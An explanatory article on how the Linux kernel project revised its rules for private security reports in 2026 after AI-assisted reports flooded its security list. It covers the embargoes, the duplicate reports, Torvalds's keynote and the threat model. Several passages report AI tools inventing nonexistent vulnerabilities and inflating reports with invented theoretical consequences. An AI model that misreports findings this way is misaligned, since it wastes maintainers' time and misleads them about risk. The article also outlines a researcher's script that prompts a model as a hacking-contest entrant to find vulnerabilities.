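# How the Linux kernel changed its rules for AI-assisted security reports in 2026

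## How does the Linux kernel receive and fix reports of security bugs?

The Linux kernel is the core program of the Linux family of operating systems. It allocates memory and processor time, controls the hardware, and keeps one user's programs from reading or changing another user's data. It runs on Android phones, most web servers, and many routers and televisions. Bugs in the kernel can give attackers a way into the machine, and since 2005 the project has had a small security team that takes private reports of them. In May 2026 the project changed its rules for these reports because people using AI tools were sending the team more than it could handle. It revised the rules again in late November.

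The kernel is very large and changes quickly. Version 7.2 has more than 43 million lines of code, according to a count by Michael Larabel of the news site Phoronix in Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). Totals depend on what is counted. In *Lines by C vs Rust*, daroc (2026), an editor at the Linux development news site LWN, counted only C code, without blank lines or comments, and got 19.2 million lines for version 6.19. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes in that release from 2,141 developers, 333 of whom had never contributed before.

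### From a patch to a release

Kernel developers work largely by e-mail. Someone who wants to fix a bug writes a patch, a piece of text showing which lines to remove and what to replace them with, along with a message explaining the change. The author posts it to the public mailing list for that part of the kernel. Other developers comment, and the author sends an improved version. Several groups also run automatic tests on posted patches. Once the maintainer, the developer responsible for that part, is satisfied, they add the patch to their own copy of the kernel source.

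From there the fix moves upward. A fix for a network card, for instance, may pass from the maintainer of that driver to the maintainers of networking as a whole, and from them to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. He is the only person who can merge changes into the mainline, the project's master copy. He can't read every patch, so he relies on the maintainers below him, who rely in turn on the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust. *How the development process works*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, gives an example from 2011 in which he had personally picked only 112 of more than 9,500 patches. Most maintainers also have day jobs, so a patch may wait some time for attention.

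A new version of the kernel comes out every two or three months. Torvalds first accepts new features as well as fixes for about two weeks, a period called the merge window. He then publishes the first release candidate, a test version with "-rc1" after its number. From then on he takes mainly fixes and publishes another candidate about once a week, usually for a total of six to nine. For example, the merge window for version 7.2 began with the release of 7.1 on 14 June 2026, and Torvalds closed it on 28 June with 7.2-rc1, after 13,412 changes, as LWN reported in *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*.

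Few people run the mainline kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases, copies important fixes into released versions only after they have reached the mainline. Distributions such as Debian or Red Hat, which package the kernel with other software, then test the fixes against their own, often older, kernels and send them to their users.

Anyone can read a patch as soon as its author posts it, but most users get the fix days or weeks later. This delay does no harm for an ordinary bug, but if the bug is a security hole, an attacker who understands the patch can exploit the hole on every machine that does not have the fix yet. Most of the rules below are meant to deal with this delay.

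### The public lists and the private list

People who find a bug in the Linux kernel normally report it publicly, to the mailing list for the affected part of the kernel. *Security bugs*, the kernel documentation file that contains the rules for security reports, explains that a closed discussion among a few people is less likely to produce the best fix, because they may overlook some legitimate use of the code and cannot test as widely. Private reporting is for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and put many users in danger. Whether a bug qualifies depends on the kernel's threat model, its written statement of what it protects against.

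A report may come with a reproducer or an exploit. A reproducer is code, or a series of steps, that triggers the bug so that developers can confirm it and later test the fix. An exploit uses the bug to gain something an attacker should not have. For example, a program that crashes a machine by sending it a malformed packet is a reproducer. It would be an exploit if it used the same flaw to give an ordinary user an administrator's powers. In practice the difference is small, because someone who has written a good reproducer has often done most of the work of writing an exploit.

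The kernel's security team reads the reports sent to the private address, security@kernel.org. The team dates from 2005, according to *Linux Kernel Security Demystified* (Kroah-Hartman, 2023), and Kroah-Hartman has belonged to it from the start. Its members are a handful of experienced core developers from different major parts of the kernel. They serve as individuals and may not tell anyone, including their employers, about an issue under discussion until the team has resolved it, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman: Linux kernel security work*. LWN's brief links this arrangement to the team's independence, since its members live under different governments. Because the team is not a formal body, it cannot sign a non-disclosure agreement, which a company reporting a bug might otherwise ask for.

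The team does not fix most of the bugs itself. Reporters should write to the maintainers of the affected code and copy in the team where the rules ask for it. A script in the kernel source lists the maintainers for any given file. Reporters should write to the team alone only if they cannot identify the maintainers. The team then triages the report, deciding whether it is valid, how urgent it is and who should deal with it. It may forward the message unchanged or tell the reporter whom to contact. It also helps to confirm bugs, brings in other developers who know the code, and guides small groups of maintainers through a procedure that is new to some of them.

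Willy Tarreau, a member of the security team, wrote in *Nice post!* (2026), a comment on LWN from 2 January, that maintainers had answered forwarded reports quickly every time, even reports of low importance. This is an insider's impression and he gives no figures, but it indicates how the team saw its work a few months before the new rules.

Those rules now require fewer messages to go through the private list. Before May 2026, Linux kernel documentation required every reporter to copy in the team. Since the November revision, reporters must do so only for a first report, a report that the developers have sent back for correction, or a report going to two maintainers or fewer (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). Other reporters can still ask the team for specific help, such as judging how serious a bug is.

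The team does not announce vulnerabilities. Its role ends when the fix is released, and it keeps the report and the discussion confidential indefinitely. People who want to warn the public, or to be credited for a discovery in a public notice, have to arrange that elsewhere.

The team also does not assign CVEs. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for a known vulnerability, which lets a software company, a customer and a news report refer to the same flaw. A separate kernel group, with its own address, assigns these numbers. It normally does so only after a fix has reached a stable kernel, although it can reserve a number earlier on request. The group deliberately assigns CVEs to many bugs. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* explains that the kernel sits so deep in the system that almost any bug in it might be exploitable, and developers often cannot tell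 when they fix it. LWN's *Kroah-Hartman: Linux CVEs, more than you ever wanted to know* reports that the project was the third-largest source of new CVEs in 2024 and the largest in 2025. A kernel CVE is therefore weak evidence that a bug is dangerous, and many concern code that a given machine does not run.

### Embargoes and the distributions

Once the kernel developers have a sound fix for a security bug, they start the release process. If the bug is already public, they release the fix immediately. Otherwise, the reporter or an affected company may ask them to hold the fix back under an embargo, an agreed period in which everyone who knows about the bug or its fix keeps quiet. The embargo can last up to 7 calendar days from the start of the release process, or up to 14 if all agree that the bug is critical enough to need longer. The only acceptable reason for an embargo is to allow time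 to test the fix and prepare to install it on large numbers of machines at once.

The 7 days start with the fix, not the report, so developers can first take three weeks to understand a bug if they need to.

Security staff at Linux distributions share a separate private mailing list, linux-distros, where they can learn of a serious flaw shortly before the public does and have updates ready. Under the policy in Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, this period of secrecy, or embargo, may last at most 14 days, preferably under 7. Whoever brought the flaw to the list must then post the details to a public list, oss-security. Openwall (2025) recorded 44 reports to linux-distros from January to July 2025, covering open-source software of all kinds, with a median embargo of 7 days. The shortest embargo lasted about 15 hours, and the longest exceeded the limit at just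 over 20 days.

On linux-distros, though, the 14 days start with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. Suppose a reporter writes to both lists on 1 March and the maintainers have a fix on 11 March. The kernel team could hold the fix until 18 March, but the distributions' 14 days run out on 15 March. If the fix took three weeks, the reporter would have to publish the flaw before a fix existed. Both groups therefore tell reporters of kernel bugs to contact the kernel developers first and write to linux-distros only once there is a fix.

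Openwall also makes an exception for the kernel. It normally treats a flaw as public once the fix is in a public repository. For flaws that the kernel's security team is handling or has just handled, it has allowed the embargo to continue after the fix is public, as long as the fix does not look like a security fix.

### "Normal bugs"

Torvalds has long disliked embargoes. In e-mails to the kernel's mailing list, Torvalds (2008) called security bugs "normal bugs", to be fixed as soon as possible and without special announcements. He argued that marking some fixes as security fixes would mislead people, since developers often don't realise that a bug they have fixed was a security hole. However, he preferred to send the patch to the public list and an example exploit privately to the security list, which is close to what the rules of November 2026 prescribe for bugs found with AI.

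Under the opposing practice, coordinated disclosure, the finder tells only those who can fix the flaw, and nobody publishes anything until users can get the fix. Its supporters point out that distributions need a few days to test a patch, and that people who defend computer systems need to know which updates are urgent. DShield's *Linus* objected at the time that if developers fix holes silently, perhaps only the attackers will notice.

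Torvalds wrote that most users run a distribution's kernel and would wait a week or two for its update anyway, so an early announcement from him would mostly help attackers. This is a fair argument against announcing security holes at the moment of the fix, but a weaker one against a short embargo, which exists to give distributions time to catch up. Much of the disagreement is about whether an attacker can pick out the one important patch among thousands before the updates arrive, a task that in 2008 required a skilled person with time to spare.

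The kernel's written rules are a compromise between the two positions. When people accused the security team of rejecting all embargoes, Deacon, a kernel developer, wrote in a patch to the rules that this claim was incorrect and might discourage people from reporting bugs.

### How the rules change

As Deacon's patch suggests, developers change the rules the same way they change code. The rules for security reports are in a text file, security-bugs.rst, in the documentation folder of the kernel source. Anyone can propose a change by sending a patch. Other developers comment on it, and it takes effect when Torvalds merges it. Each change has an author, a date and a stated reason. For example, the log in the Linux kernel documentation shows that Tarreau revised the file in October 2023 because linux-distros had relaxed its own rules. In August 2025, he added ten lines about the cooperation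 the team expects from reporters.

Websites keep copies of the rules from different dates, so a reporter who finds an old copy may follow instructions that no longer apply.

Torvalds merged the November revision, a set of 14 patches by Tarreau, on 29 November 2026, just before the release candidate 7.4-rc5, according to Goodtech's *Linux 7.4*. Six months of small edits had left the file untidy. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes how the largest patch only put paragraphs in a better order, while each of the others changed a single paragraph. The patches also removed the security list's address from two other documents, the guide to submitting patches and the one for networking developers. Tarreau thought the address's presence there might explain why so many people writing to the list had plainly never read its rules.

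## Why did AI-assisted reports overwhelm the security list?

In early 2026 the security list was receiving several reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most of the new reports described real bugs, so the team could not just delete them. But many went to the wrong people, repeated an earlier report, presented an ordinary bug as a security hole, or were pages long, and each of these faults meant extra messages for the team.

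### How many reports arrived

The best figures come from Willy Tarreau of the security team, who wrote in a comment on LWN in late March 2026 that the list received two to three reports a week "maybe two years ago" and probably ten a week over the past year. Since the beginning of 2026, it had received 5 to 10 a day, with the most reports on Fridays and Tuesdays (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Five to ten reports a day is 35 to 70 a week, about 12 to 35 times the two or three a week that the team received two years earlier. The true increase is probably well inside that range, because Tarreau gave 5 and 10 as the counts for quieter and busier days. If an average day brought seven reports, the team received 49 a week, which is 16 to 25 times the old volume and about five times that of 2025. These figures assume that people send reports at weekends too. Over a five-day week, the full range drops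 to about 8 to 25 times.

Tarreau was writing from memory, and the list is private, so nobody outside the team can count the messages. But other projects saw something similar. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. He wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. Curl was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them.

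The number of kernel CVEs also rose, from 64 in January 2026 to 191 in February and 171 in March, according to LWN's *Weekly Edition for April 16, 2026* (2026). These counts are only a rough indication of how many reports the security list received, since kernel CVEs also cover bugs that nobody reported to the list.

Tarreau hoped the rise would be temporary. He suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, and so were clearing a long backlog of bugs. In *Significant raise of reports*, the LWN reader rgmoore (2026) agreed, but said the backlog would fill up again unless developers applied the same scrutiny to new code before merging it.

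### From false reports to real ones

The early AI-assisted reports were mostly worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman complained about several reports a week that were false because the tool could not interpret C, the language most of the kernel is written in. The senders had not tested the changes they proposed. Around mid-2025, another kernel developer, Christian Brauner, noticed strange messages to the security list that described normal system behaviour as a vulnerability.

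The number of these reports is unclear. In LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025), Kroah-Hartman estimated that there was about one hallucinated report a week, which he thought was "not bad" compared with other projects. Tarreau, however, blamed "AI slop" for the whole increase from two or three reports a week to ten, which implies seven or eight bad ones a week. The two men may have been describing different months, or Kroah-Hartman may have counted only entirely invented reports.

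By March 2026 both were describing a different problem. In an interview published on 26 March by the technology news site The Register, Kroah-Hartman said the reports had become real. He repeated the point that day in a discussion started by hanno (2026), a security specialist who had been sceptical of AI. hanno had at first discounted the successes of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reasoning that anyone with that much money and a team of experts could find bugs in a large program. Reports from many unrelated projects had changed his mind. A developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux distributions, added that the quality of the reports there had "skyrocketed" late in 2025.

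Better models explain much of this. In 2024 Google's security researchers found that language models could identify real flaws in small test problems, but only with a lot of structure and help. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found vulnerabilities in important open-source software, including the Linux kernel, with much less help. LWN, which traces this history in the *Weekly Edition*, also notes that Stenberg gave a talk in early February about worthless AI-written reports, but two months later was spending hours a day on "really good" ones.

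As the reports became more accurate, the team's work got harder, because developers can close a false report once they recognize it but still have to fix the bug in a correct one. Tarreau said that most reports were now correct and that the team had needed extra maintainers to handle them.

More reports were still to come. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a March talk that his team had more than 500 potentially exploitable kernel crashes to review. A person has to check each one before the real ones go to the kernel's security team, because the models still sometimes invent problems. If all 500 were real, this one research group would have produced 50 to 100 days' worth of reports at the rate Tarreau described.

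The team also still received poor reports. In new text for the rules, posted on 9 May, Tarreau (2026, *Documentation*) wrote that AI-assisted reports were overloading maintainers, who sometimes had to ignore them because of their "poor quality or accuracy". This is compatible with what he had said in March, because a report can be right that a bug exists and still be wrong about how serious it is, which versions it affects or how to fix it. By the spring of 2026, reports of this kind caused much of the team's trouble.

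### Finding the right maintainers

Forwarding reports took up most of the team's time. In the notes to an earlier set of patches, from 3 April, Tarreau estimated it at 80% of the work. A team member would read the report to see which part of the kernel it concerned, run the script that lists the maintainers, forward the report to them, and reply to the reporter, copying the maintainers. None of this needs an experienced kernel developer, and any reporter who knows which file contains the bug can run the same script.

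The project's own rules partly caused this. Until those patches, the rules began with an instruction to report security bugs to the security team, and they included no guidance on finding the maintainers. A first-time reporter whose AI tool had just found a kernel bug would naturally write to the only address on the page. When the team received two or three reports a week, it had time to redirect people by hand.

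In his patches, Tarreau told reporters to write to the maintainers and copy in the security team. This left the team with less to forward, but it still received every report and the replies. On 9 May, Tarreau wrote that the team was dealing with "way more messages than really needed", and that most groups of maintainers could handle reports without it. He especially wanted to reduce mail from prolific reporters, who had sent enough reports to know the procedure.

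Some messages did not belong on the list. In *Documentation/security-bugs*, a 2023 discussion of an earlier revision of the rules, a member of the team said that about once a week someone reported a flaw in a different program or on a website. This was before the surge in AI-assisted reports, so AI did not cause all the misdirected mail.

The team also spent much of its time asking reporters for things they could have sent in the first place. Tarreau described the team as "begging" reporters for patches, or for patches in the usual format. Most reporters were willing to provide them but hadn't known that it would help.

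### Duplicates

In his March comment, Tarreau said the team was now seeing cases every day of two people reporting the same bug, found with the same tool or slightly different ones, which had never happened before. On 6 May he wrote to the kernel's mailing list that the number of duplicates had "exploded" in recent weeks, with up to three reports of one issue within two days. Two days later he counted about one duplicate a day over the previous week and said that some bugs had two. In a message quoted by Peisach (2026) in *Documentation*, Kroah-Hartman wrote that there had been so many duplicates over the past two months that "it's not funny".

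One duplicate a day is fewer than these descriptions suggest. If the team was still receiving 5 to 10 reports a day in May, duplicates made up 10 to 20% of them. The number of duplicates was also about the same as in March, when Tarreau was already seeing them daily.

However, Tarreau seems to have counted only cases in which several people reported the same bug at nearly the same time. Many other reports concerned bugs that developers had already fixed. He wrote in April that these were "a significant part" of the total, but gave no number. Someone who runs an AI tool on a kernel from last year can unknowingly report bugs that are no longer in the current version. If the reporter doesn't check for this, the security team has to. The April patches therefore required every report to list the affected versions.

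Linus Torvalds had both sorts in mind on 17 May, when he announced the release candidate 7.1-rc4. His message, which GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026) reprints in full, said the flood of AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", with "enormous duplication". He wrote that people were spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier. "All their time" is an exaggeration, but Tarreau had been complaining about the same two tasks since March.

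Strangers find the same bug in the same week because they give the same AI tools the same task. Carlini showed in his talk how simple that task can be. For each file in a program's source code, his script started Claude, told it that it was taking part in a hacking contest, and asked it to report the most serious vulnerability it could find in that file. Anyone who ran this script on the same version of the kernel would give the model the same files and instructions. The answers would vary somewhat between runs, but a bug that the model finds easily would probably come up repeatedly. Before these tools, two researchers would usually have chosen different parts of the kernel and read them with different ideas about what might be wrong.

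Tarreau wrote that most of the reporters believed they had done something exceptional, not suspecting that they were all doing "the same exceptional thing".

People who find a security bug can't check whether someone has already reported it to the private list, because only the security team and the people it brings in can see those reports. The second and third finders therefore write in as if they were the first. With an ordinary bug, they could search the archives of the public mailing lists. The secrecy can also last for weeks, and other people's tools can keep finding the bug until the fix is public. Torvalds made the same complaint in his May message, and it is one reason the new rules treat a bug found with AI as public.

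For example, suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each run the same AI tool on the same network driver, find the same bug, and report it only to the security list.

- On Monday a member of the team looks up the maintainers, forwards Ana's report to them and writes back to her. That makes two messages.
- On Tuesday Ben's report arrives. It names a different function and predicts a different consequence, so nobody recognises the bug. The team again forwards the report and writes back. A maintainer compares the two reports and answers that they describe the same bug, and the team passes this on to Ben. That makes four messages.
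- On Wednesday the same thing happens with Carla's report, for another four.

The three reports led to ten messages about one bug. The team wrote eight of them and the maintainers wrote two. If only Ana had reported the bug, the team would have had to write just two. If all three reporters had written straight to the maintainers, the team would have sent nothing, and the maintainers would only have had to tell Ben and Carla that they already knew about the bug. If Ana had posted her report publicly, Ben and Carla could have found it before writing, although not everyone would have looked.

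In this example, most of the extra work comes from forwarding. A duplicate sent directly to the right maintainer takes one short reply, while one sent to the security list first takes four messages, three of them from the team.

### Ordinary bugs sent as security bugs

Most of the bugs that reached the team did not need to be private. In his text of 9 May, Tarreau describes most of them as regular bugs that people mistook for security bugs because they did not know the kernel's threat model. A typical case is a crash that only the machine's administrator can cause. The bug is real and needs fixing, but an administrator can already shut the machine down, so an attacker gains nothing from it.

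So although most reports were correct, most did not concern security bugs. The systemd developer in hanno's discussion had noticed the same pattern. He thought language models could not understand a complicated security model, so they often mislabeled real bugs as security issues. Another participant replied that people have the same difficulty, because spotting a bug is often easier than deciding whether it matters for security, and even specialists argue over borderline cases.

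Reporters and AI tools also had no single place to look up what the kernel is supposed to protect against until Tarreau's May patches, which included a document setting out the threat model.

Some reporters probably didn't consider whether their bug belonged on the security list. Torvalds said in Minneapolis that when people find a bug with AI, their first reaction sometimes seems to be to send it to the security list in case it has security implications (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*). This is a reasonable precaution for the reporter, since publishing a real security hole by mistake could do harm. But the security team then has to work out whether the bug is dangerous and explain its answer. Meanwhile, the developers who would normally deal with it on a public list may not have heard of it.

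### Reports too long to read

The reports were also tiring to read. Tarreau's May text describes AI-written reports as excessively long, with so many sections and so much detail that the reader struggles to find the affected files and versions. Many are full of Markdown, a system of asterisks, hash signs and other marks that some programs turn into headings and bold type. Kernel developers read and answer e-mail as plain text, so the marks only clutter the message. The marks also don't survive quoting when somebody forwards or answers the report. Some people read Markdown with an online viewer, which is unsuitable for confidential reports.

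The section on impact is the worst part for someone doing triage. Tarreau complained that many reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". The team needs a fact it can check, such as that the bug lets any user take control of the network settings. If the report instead lists everything an attacker might do, a developer has to work through the list to find out whether any of it is true. Long reports presumably also make duplicates harder to spot, since two of them can describe the same faulty line in different terms.

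Sometimes the team gave up and asked the sender to shorten the report and resend it, which meant another exchange of messages. On 8 May, Joshua Peisach, who was following the discussion on the mailing list, suggested that there might be a way to filter out e-mails written by language models. Tarreau answered "No", and compared reading the list to taking a shower under Niagara Falls. Because most of the reports were correct, such a filter would also have discarded reports of many real bugs, some of them dangerous.

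## What did Torvalds announce in Minneapolis, and what was already in force?

Torvalds announced no new rules in Minneapolis. On 20 May 2026, he told a conference audience there to treat any bug found with AI as public, but he had merged that rule into the kernel documentation five days earlier. He was one of the two people who had asked for it. Another rule, which lets developers drop a report when its sender stops answering questions, probably dates from August 2025.

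### The conversation on stage

Torvalds doesn't enjoy giving talks, so at Linux Foundation conferences he takes questions from Dirk Hohndel, a consultant and former chief open source officer of the software company VMware. *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the Minneapolis conversation was their 30th. It was scheduled for half an hour on the last morning of the conference (Open Source Summit, 2026), and they spent some of it on 3D printing and a guitar pedal that Torvalds had designed.

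When Hohndel asked how the kernel was doing, Torvalds answered that the development process had stayed the same for about 20 years, and that "about half a year ago, things changed". The past two releases had about 20% more commits than the project had seen for many years. At first he thought companies were hurrying to get code into version 7.0 because of the round number, as they had with 6.0. He later decided the cause was AI tools, which had become good enough for a lot of people to use.

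A commit is a change that a maintainer has accepted. Some coverage of the keynote instead reported a 20% jump in submissions, many of which maintainers reject. A 20% rise is small compared with the roughly fivefold increase on the security list since 2025. The 20% figure is evidence that AI was affecting ordinary kernel development too, but it doesn't measure how overloaded the security team was.

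On the security list, Torvalds repeated his complaint about duplicates. Different people using the same AI tool often got slightly different descriptions of one bug, which made the duplicates harder to recognise. He concluded that anyone who finds a bug with AI "should basically consider it to be public", because dozens of others have probably found it too.

He also warned against publishing serious flaws before the developers can fix them. Security companies have a motive to do this, because being first gets them attention from the trade press. "Don't be that guy," he said. Twice recently, the kernel developers had learned of a flaw at the same time as everyone else, including attackers, which left them no time to prepare patches.

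Under the written rules, reporters describe the bug openly but do not post a reproducer, the code that triggers it. Without this distinction, the two pieces of advice would seem to conflict, because it is hard to see what harm publishing a bug found with AI could do if it is already public.

Torvalds was optimistic about the long run. He called his relationship with AI "love-hate" and expected some short-term pain, including a risk that maintainers would burn out if the project managed the reports badly. But he thought finding bugs was good, because "the real problem is all the bugs you didn't find". The headline of ZDNET's 21 May report, *Linus Torvalds on the AI claim that makes him angry*, refers to a different remark. Torvalds said he gets angry when people say that AI writes 99% of their code, because by the same reasoning compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions,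 write 100% of it.

### How the speech compares with the written rules

The table compares press accounts of the keynote with the rules in force that morning, after Torvalds had merged Tarreau's patches.

| Subject | On stage, 20 May | Written rule that day | In the rules since |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-found bugs | Consider them public | Reporters must treat them as public | 15 May 2026 |
| Exploits | Do not publish a serious flaw before the developers can fix it | Do not post a reproducer for an AI-found bug; mention that you have one | 15 May 2026 |
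| Patches | Ideally, send one with the report | Have the AI tool propose a fix, and test it before reporting | April 2026 as a general recommendation; 15 May for AI-assisted reports |
| Unanswered questions | The report gets low priority | Developers may abandon the report | Probably August 2025 |

The written rule on AI-found bugs is stricter than Torvalds's speech. He qualified his statement with "basically", while reporters must follow the rule even if they have "valid reasons to believe" that nobody else knows of the bug. The rule on exploits is also stricter in one respect. Torvalds was talking about when to publish, so a reporter might think he allowed publishing an exploit once a fix exists. Tarreau's sentence about reproducers has no such time limit.

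The entry on patches comes from a journalist's summary of the new guidelines. Torvalds had made the same request in his own words three days earlier.

The press accounts differ most on drive-by reports. ZDNET reports that Torvalds described them as a danger to small projects, which have few people to handle them. Other coverage says the kernel project uses tools to identify these reports and lower their priority. Both accounts can be true, since Torvalds's warning concerned other projects. The written rules don't rank reports, but they allow a report to be dropped if its sender "does not respond promptly or cannot effectively discuss their findings".

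It is also unclear which tools would do the ranking. The one Torvalds named was Sashiko, an automated reviewer. He said its reviews were sometimes not great but quite often found real issues. But according to Rudra, Sashiko reviews fixes that people post to the mailing lists. That helps maintainers judge a patch, but not predict whether the person who reported a bug will answer an e-mail.

The word "drive-by" caused some confusion because it was used in two senses. In coverage of the keynote, it means someone who won't answer questions. In *Linux 7.1-rc4*, his message to the kernel mailing list on 17 May, Torvalds (2026) used it for someone who sends "a random report with no real understanding". The two groups overlap, because a person who doesn't understand a report can't say much about it. But someone who understood the bug and didn't answer questions would be a drive-by reporter only in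 the first sense.

### How the May rules came about

The rule about unresponsive senders is the oldest of the four. It predates Tarreau's May patches, which left it unchanged. It probably dates from his August 2025 addition about cooperation with reporters.

The next change came on 2 April 2026, when Tarreau sent Kroah-Hartman three patches about reports in general. They contained the guidance on finding maintainers, a reminder to use a working e-mail address, and a list of what every report must include. Tarreau wrote that they covered the difficulties the team had faced that week. He hoped the team would no longer have to look up maintainers "for 90% of reports", and wanted the patches merged quickly so that the team could point people with incomplete reports to the public page. The patches were in place within days, for the release candidate 7.0-rc7.

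The resulting text did not mention AI, but it contained an exception that applied to many AI-assisted reports. Reporters were told not to write to a public list at first unless the bug was already public or trivial to discover. The example in the Linux kernel documentation was a bug found by a widely available scanning tool that anyone could run again. In April, a reporter who had found a bug with a popular AI model could reasonably have relied on this exception.

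On 26 April Tarreau posted the first version of the patches that became the May rules. The patches covered when to leave the security list out of a message, which kinds of bugs don't need private handling, and what an AI-assisted report must contain. He called the text "probably perfectible" but thought it could help immediately. He proposed to keep making small improvements and watch their effects.

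He posted a second version on 3 May. Kroah-Hartman had approved the part about AI and suggested moving the threat model into its own file, which made up 236 of the 340 lines the patches finally added.

The best known of the new rules, that AI-found bugs are public, came last. It first appeared in the third version of the patches, dated 9 May, within a week of the second. Tarreau's list of changes for that version includes "AI is public, from Linus and Greg". He also complained about duplicates that week.

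The requirements for AI-assisted reports hardly changed in that week. The patch containing them added 55 lines in Tarreau's second version and 57 in the accepted version. The new rule went into a different patch, which explains what counts as a security bug. Tarreau also added "use of AI-based tools" to the old exception for scanning tools. So before May, people who found a bug with a widely available tool were allowed to report it publicly, and afterwards people who found one with AI were required to report it publicly.

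Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and also counts kernel changes for LWN, accepted the patches on 12 May. He put them with his corrections to existing documents, so they did not have to wait for the next merge window. They spent a few days in linux-next, a test version of the kernel that combines changes waiting to go in, and then went to Torvalds. Larabel (2026) reported on 15 May, in *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug*, that Torvalds had merged them that day.

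Two days later Torvalds drew attention to them in his message about 7.1-rc4, writing that some of the documentation updates "might be worth highlighting". He explained that AI-detected bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4* (2026) linked this passage to Tarreau's patches. Torvalds told people who wanted to be useful to read the documentation and "create a patch too".

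Torvalds's description of the list attracted more attention than the rules did. The Register's *Linux security mailing list 'almost unmanageable'* (2026) contrasted his remarks with those of Kroah-Hartman, who had recently told the same publication that AI was becoming more useful to open-source projects. The two men were closer than this contrast suggests. Both had asked for the public rule, and on stage three days later Torvalds was just as positive about the bugs AI was finding.

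### The revision of November 2026

The May text soon changed. In his reply to Corbet, Tarreau wrote that he was "not fond" of how it spread the choice between public and private reporting across several sections. He planned a single section on how to decide, followed by one on whom to contact.

Over the following months, the rules first grew longer. In a copy of the Linux kernel documentation from between the two revisions, reporters could no longer write "latest mainline", which means something different every day, and had to give an exact version or commit identifier. Under new instructions for people who use an AI assistant, the assistant should read the rules and the threat model first, check that the bug is real, and prepare a plain-text report with a list of recipients.

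The additions introduced a contradiction into the file. Under one passage, reporters would still post an AI-assisted report to a public list and withhold only the reproducer. But AI assistants following the new instructions further down would address only the patch to the public list, and send both the report and the reproducer to the maintainers alone.

Torvalds merged Tarreau's 14 patches on 29 November, which settled this in favour of the newer instructions. According to Pogorelec, the fix and a description of it now go to the public lists. The report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers, with a pointer to the public patch. Tarreau set out to fix untidiness, much the same fault he had found in his own text in May.

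The revision also changed the oldest of the four rules, which now gives reporters 7 days to answer questions instead of asking them to respond "promptly".

The November changes kept the central rule that developers treat an AI-found bug as public, though headlines called the changes a rewrite. The new procedure changes where the report goes. Someone who learned the rule from the coverage in May and now posts a full report to a public mailing list, without the reproducer, would be following the old procedure.

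## Which bugs belong on the private security list?

Few bugs belong on the private list. Under the test that Tarreau added in May 2026, a bug belongs there only if it gives an attacker a capability they should not have on a correctly configured production system, is easy to exploit, and threatens many users. Reporters can check the first condition against the threat model in threat-model.rst.

### The three conditions

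"Capability" in this test has its everyday meaning of something the attacker can do, such as reading another user's e-mail. Reporters should ask whether the bug crosses a trust boundary, which means letting someone do what the system reserves for more trusted people. For example, a website visitor who gains control of the server has crossed a trust boundary, but a user who deletes their own files has not.

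A production system is one in daily use rather than a developer's test machine. "Correctly configured" excludes vulnerabilities the administrator created, for example by letting every user write to a file that controls the kernel.

Tarreau gave no measure of how easy a bug must be to exploit. The Linux kernel documentation comes closest, by treating a bug that nobody can reproduce as not exploitable and therefore not a security bug. This is a sensible way to handle speculative reports, but it is too narrow as a definition of a security bug. Some bugs appear only when two events happen at almost the same instant, and a more patient attacker might trigger one that the reporter could not.

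The rules don't define "many users" either, but they contain some hints. If nobody can test a fix because testing requires rare hardware or a network protocol that almost nobody uses, the bug is probably not a security bug. Code that has one maintainer and hasn't changed for more than a year probably has hardly any users left. The lack of changes is the less reliable sign, because code that works well can also go a year without them.

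The last two conditions are about urgency. A flaw that lets any user take over a machine with a rare network card is a vulnerability and needs a fix. But it threatens few users, so on a strict reading it doesn't need to go to the private list.

### What the kernel promises

The Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* contains two groups of promises, which hold by default on common processors.

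One group concerns isolation between users. A user here is an account, which may belong to a person or a program such as a web server. Ordinary users can keep their files, their programs' memory, and their network traffic private from other ordinary users of the same machine. They can also stop those users from watching what their programs do.

The other group concerns capabilities, the separate permissions into which Linux divides the administrator's powers. For example, CAP_NET_ADMIN lets a program change the network settings, and CAP_SYS_PTRACE lets it observe other users' programs. A user without elevated capabilities must not be able to change the kernel's configuration or memory, gain new capabilities, or crash or freeze the machine. Tarreau's text originally named only CAP_SYS_ADMIN, the broadest of these permissions. The change log in the Linux kernel documentation's *threat model*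 (2026) shows that Corbet widened the wording on 14 May, because several other capabilities give similar power.

Users can also hold capabilities that work only inside a user namespace, a closed-off part of the system where an ordinary user can act as administrator. Container software often relies on these namespaces. The user may change settings inside the namespace, but must not be able to load code into the kernel or change the machine's clock.

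These promises depend on the hardware working as specified. When a processor has a flaw that leaks data, kernel developers usually try to limit the damage, but they don't guarantee success. They also call a bug a mere weakness if an attacker can use it only after breaking some other protection.

### What the threat model excludes

The table shows the excluded classes as they stood in early November 2026.

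| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Kernels that nobody maintains any more, settings that weaken security, debugging features, experimental code, and code from outside the project | A crash that happens only with a developers' memory checker switched on |
| Excess initial privileges | Attackers who already had the power to do the harm | The administrator crashes the machine by writing to a privileged device |
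| Out of production use | Attacks that work only in a laboratory, or need an unrealistic number of attempts | Guessing a number used in network traffic on a machine that is doing nothing else |
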